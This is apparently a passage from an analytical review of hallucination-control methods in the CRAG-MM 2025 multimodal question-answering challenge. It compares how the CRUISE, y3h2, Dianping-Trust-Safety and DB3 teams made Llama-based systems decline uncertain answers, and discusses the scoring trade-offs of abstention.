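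Taking the figures at face value, plain retrieval would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.17 points. But with a penalty of 4 points (c = 4), the winning system would score 29.3 − 4 × 9.6 = −9.1, which is worse than the zero it would get by declining every question. It was right on 75% of the questions it answered, and it would need more than 80% to score above zero at that penalty.

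Wang and colleagues don't name the winning team, and the figures they report for it match none of the published results. Team_NVIDIA officially won the task that included web search, but it abstained on 77.4% of questions on the leaderboard. More lenient marking could count some wrong answers as right, but it would not count that many abstentions as answers. The figures therefore can't safely be credited to any of the entries described below.

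Many teams would have scored higher by not answering any questions. *EURECOM participation @CRAG-MM 2025 challenge* (2025) describes a system that identified the object, searched with a crop of it and reranked web pages. It scored −17.6 with web search, placing 43rd, and −8.1 on conversations, placing 39th.

### Comparing answers with and without evidence

The CRUISE team, from the University of New South Wales, came third in the image-search task with a final score of 6.7. ADM+S Centre's *Award winning tech enhances information retrieval in wearable AI devices* quotes the team as surprised by the result, since its entry had ranked only within the top ten before the human marking. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* sets out the steps:

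1. A small Llama model with 1 billion parameters judges whether the question needs outside information and whether it concerns current events.
2. The main Llama model describes the photo in one sentence, with the question in mind. The system retrieves ten items, splits them into paragraphs and keeps up to three that best fit the question and description.
3. The main model answers once with these paragraphs and once without them, then judges whether the two answers agree.
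4. It checks the evidence-based answer against the photo and the paragraphs, and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1.
5. The system gives the answer only if the two answers agree and the score is at least 0.9, or 1.0 when it kept no paragraphs. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

The second step includes a cut-off for removing poor evidence,

θ = max(0.1, median − 1.5 × MAD),

where the median is that of the ten highest relevance scores, and MAD is the median distance of those scores from it. This is less strict than it looks. The top three of ten scores can't be below the median, so only the fixed minimum of 0.1 can ever exclude them. An article on a look-alike that gives the date of a wooden church would easily pass.

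The third step offers better protection, because the model's answer without search would probably differ from 1764 and the system would abstain. Like the similar checks tested on GIB-200K, it also blocks correct facts that the model couldn't produce without search, so search can add little. The check also fails if the model misidentifies the village church as the larger one and answers 1764 without search, because both answers then agree and the article supports them.

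The reported percentages fit a local test of 104 questions. Plain retrieval got 29 right and 65 wrong. The full system got 15 right and 3 wrong, and declined the other 86. Without the confidence score, it got 5 right and none wrong. Under the published rule, a confidence score can only block answers, yet adding it increased the number of answers from 5 to 18. The version without the score must have followed a different rule, so the test doesn't show how much each check contributes.

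### Detecting errors from the model's internal states

*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes the y3h2 team's entry, which finished fifth. The model answered from the photo and question without search, and a set of detectors then determined whether the system returned the answer.

To build the detectors, the team had Llama answer practice questions and recorded the numbers that its layers and attention heads computed for each word. Averaging these over the answer gives a list e for each layer or head. A grader marked each answer right or wrong, and the team fitted a simple formula to predict the mark:

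ŷ = σ(w · e + b),

where w and b are fitted weights and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The team kept the 65 most useful detectors, 7 based on layers and 58 on attention heads. The system averages their predictions and replies "I don't know" unless the average exceeds 0.65.

The best cut-off under the contest's scoring would be 0.5 if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. The team chose 0.65 because it gave the highest score on the public test questions, which suggests that the detectors somewhat overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct.

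On single questions, the detectors reduced wrong answers from 73.5% to 4.5% and right ones from 20.7% to 8.2%. Truthfulness rose from −52.8 to 3.6, and was also 3.6 on the private test. Simpler methods did worse. Declining whenever the model gave its words a low probability scored −2.0 at best, and asking the model beforehand whether the question could be answered from the photo scored −3.9. The detectors therefore used information that the model's word probabilities did not capture.

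These detectors can't identify mismatched evidence because the system retrieves none. They estimate whether the model's internal state resembles those in which it previously answered correctly. A retrieved page about a look-alike could produce a state similar to the one the model is in when it knows the answer, and detectors trained without retrieved text have no examples from which to learn the difference. MMA-RAG comes closer to detecting mismatches by comparing internal states with and without a screenshot of search results, but it chooses between two answers instead of abstaining.

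### Training the model to decline

Dianping-Trust-Safety, a team from the Chinese company Meituan, won the image-search task and came third in the conversation task. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Llama to decide for itself when not to answer.

Llama was first trained to imitate GPT-4.1's responses. GPT-4.1 was given each question with its correct answer, classified the question as answerable or not, and wrote either the reasoning and answer or a refusal with a reason. Llama was then trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward based on the contest's scoring and another for using the required format.

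At first, this made the model refuse almost every question. After the imitation stage, Llama was right on only about 34% of the questions it answered, so an answer scored 2 × 0.34 − 1 = −0.32 on average, and the model could easily raise its score by refusing. The team therefore began training with about 1,300 easy questions, which GPT-4.1 could answer correctly. It then used equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and finally one easy question for every two hard ones, roughly the proportion in the contest.

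The table shows the team's local results for single questions, in per cent, with the truthfulness score in the last column.

| Version | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 19.7 | 8.5 | 71.8 | −52.0 |
| After imitating GPT-4.1 | 26.2 | 23.7 | 50.1 | −23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without easy questions first | 5.9 | 90.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with easy questions first | 19.0 | 71.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
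| The same, with web search | 28.2 | 58.7 | 13.1 | 15.1 |

After the easy stage of training, the model with web search answered 34.9% of questions correctly and 59.5% incorrectly. By the end, correct answers had fallen by 6.7 percentage points and incorrect ones by 46.4. The model had learned to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

BlackPearl also found that the number of refusals in the training data affected its score. Changing the training answer to "I don't know" wherever Llama had answered wrongly raised its conversation score from 7.0 to 13.2. After other improvements had brought the score to 15.1, slightly reducing the share of these refusals raised it to 17.6.

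Dianping-Trust-Safety won the image-search task without using image search. Zhang and colleagues found that image search added so much noise that results were sometimes worse than with no search, even when they cropped the photos by hand. Leaving it out keeps look-alikes out of the evidence, but also gives up any help from the image collection. Web search brings back the risk of retrieving evidence about the wrong object, because Llama has to name the object in its search query.

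The reward depends on the final answer, so the training doesn't distinguish a wrong page from a hard question. The model may have learned to decline when a page doesn't match the photo, since its training for the web-search task included retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it had. An experiment could do so by replacing the retrieved pages with pages about look-alikes and counting how often the model declined.

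### Checking whether two pictures show the same thing

DB3, a team from Peking University and Huawei, came second in both single-question tasks and first in the conversation task. It also won the grand prize for questions about photos taken with glasses. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the final system and several ideas that the team left out.

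The final system first sorts each question by subject. For plants, it looks up facts in the image collection by matching text. It sends mathematics questions to calculation tools and most others to web search. For web search, Llama rewrites the question to name the object in the photo, and a reranker orders the retrieved passages. Several trained versions of the model then answer, and the system combines their answers.

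Rewriting a question depends on recognising the object, which the models often failed to do. GPT-4o correctly named the object for about 40% of questions, and Llama for about 20%. The team estimated that the system could answer about 33% of questions correctly without rewriting, 44% with a trained Llama rewriting them, and 46% with GPT-4o. The estimate rose to 60% when GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while rewriting, though some of that gain may come from clues in the answer other than the object's name.

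To control hallucinations, the team treated any question that the current system got wrong as unanswerable. It trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on those questions, and a right answer to "I don't know" on the rest. It also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of k for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected reward when the probability p of being right is above 1/(1 + k), so k = 1 gives the contest's threshold of 1/2, and k = 1/4 would give the 4/5 needed when errors are serious.

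Another method compared answers from different versions of the model and kept the answer most of them supported. The team could also block a whole subject if no version scored above zero on it. Elaborate combinations did very well in local tests but much worse online, because the team had overfitted them to its own validation questions. The team submitted a simpler combination.

These methods rely on how often the system has failed on similar questions or how much its versions disagree, and neither measure tests the evidence directly. Versions trained from the same Llama model may all accept the same look-alike, and the system would then treat their agreement as support for the wrong answer.

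Xia and colleagues also tested directly for visual mismatch. They used a separate model to find the object in the query photo, then asked a vision-language model whether each retrieved picture showed the same entity, and discarded the pictures that didn't. With GPT-4o as the judge, this improved the system's answers by 10%. The contest didn't allow GPT-4o, so the team trained Llama to make the same judgements, but the improvement fell to 2%. They left the check out of the final system because the gain was small and they didn't have time to integrate it.

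Among the checks these four teams describe, this is the only one designed specifically to find a look-alike among the retrieved pictures. It could reject the larger church before that church's date reached the prompt. How well it worked depended heavily on the model making the comparison, and the small model the rules allowed was not good enough for the check to help much.

### Whether a system that usually declines is useful

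Users may well stop asking questions if their glasses reply "I don't know" to seven out of ten. Meta evidently saw this risk, since it reviewed abstention rates before announcing the results. It found the winners' rates acceptable and disqualified none of the top teams.

The usual reply is that the right abstention rate depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong date does a tourist little harm, but for someone with a nut allergy a refusal is safer than a wrong answer, because it at least prompts them to read the label.

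This reply justifies abstaining, but it doesn't show that these systems were reliable enough for questions where a wrong answer does serious harm. On the automatic leaderboard, Dianping-Trust-Safety declined 71% of the image-search questions and was right on only 63% of the ones it answered. That is above the contest's threshold but well below the 80% needed when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. CRUISE's system was right on 15 of its 18 answers, or 83%, but the margin of error is wide with so few answers.

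The contest also gave a refusal a score of zero, as if it did the user no harm. If an abstention instead loses d points, perhaps for the user's lost time or frustration, answering has the higher expected score when p is above (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and d = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In conversations, a refusal could hurt an entry even under the contest's rules, because it counted as a failure and two failures in a row ended the conversation.

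The tourist and the person with the allergy need different thresholds. A developer could raise the y3h2 team's cut-off for questions about food and lower it for questions about architecture, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has the penalty for errors built into its training. DB3's system already sorts questions by subject, which could help in choosing the threshold.

Raising the cut-off removes the answers the system is least sure of. If a look-alike has made the system confident in a wrong answer, that answer may be among the last removed, and a developer who kept raising the cut-off could lose many correct answers first. None of the four teams reports how many of its remaining wrong answers were of this kind.
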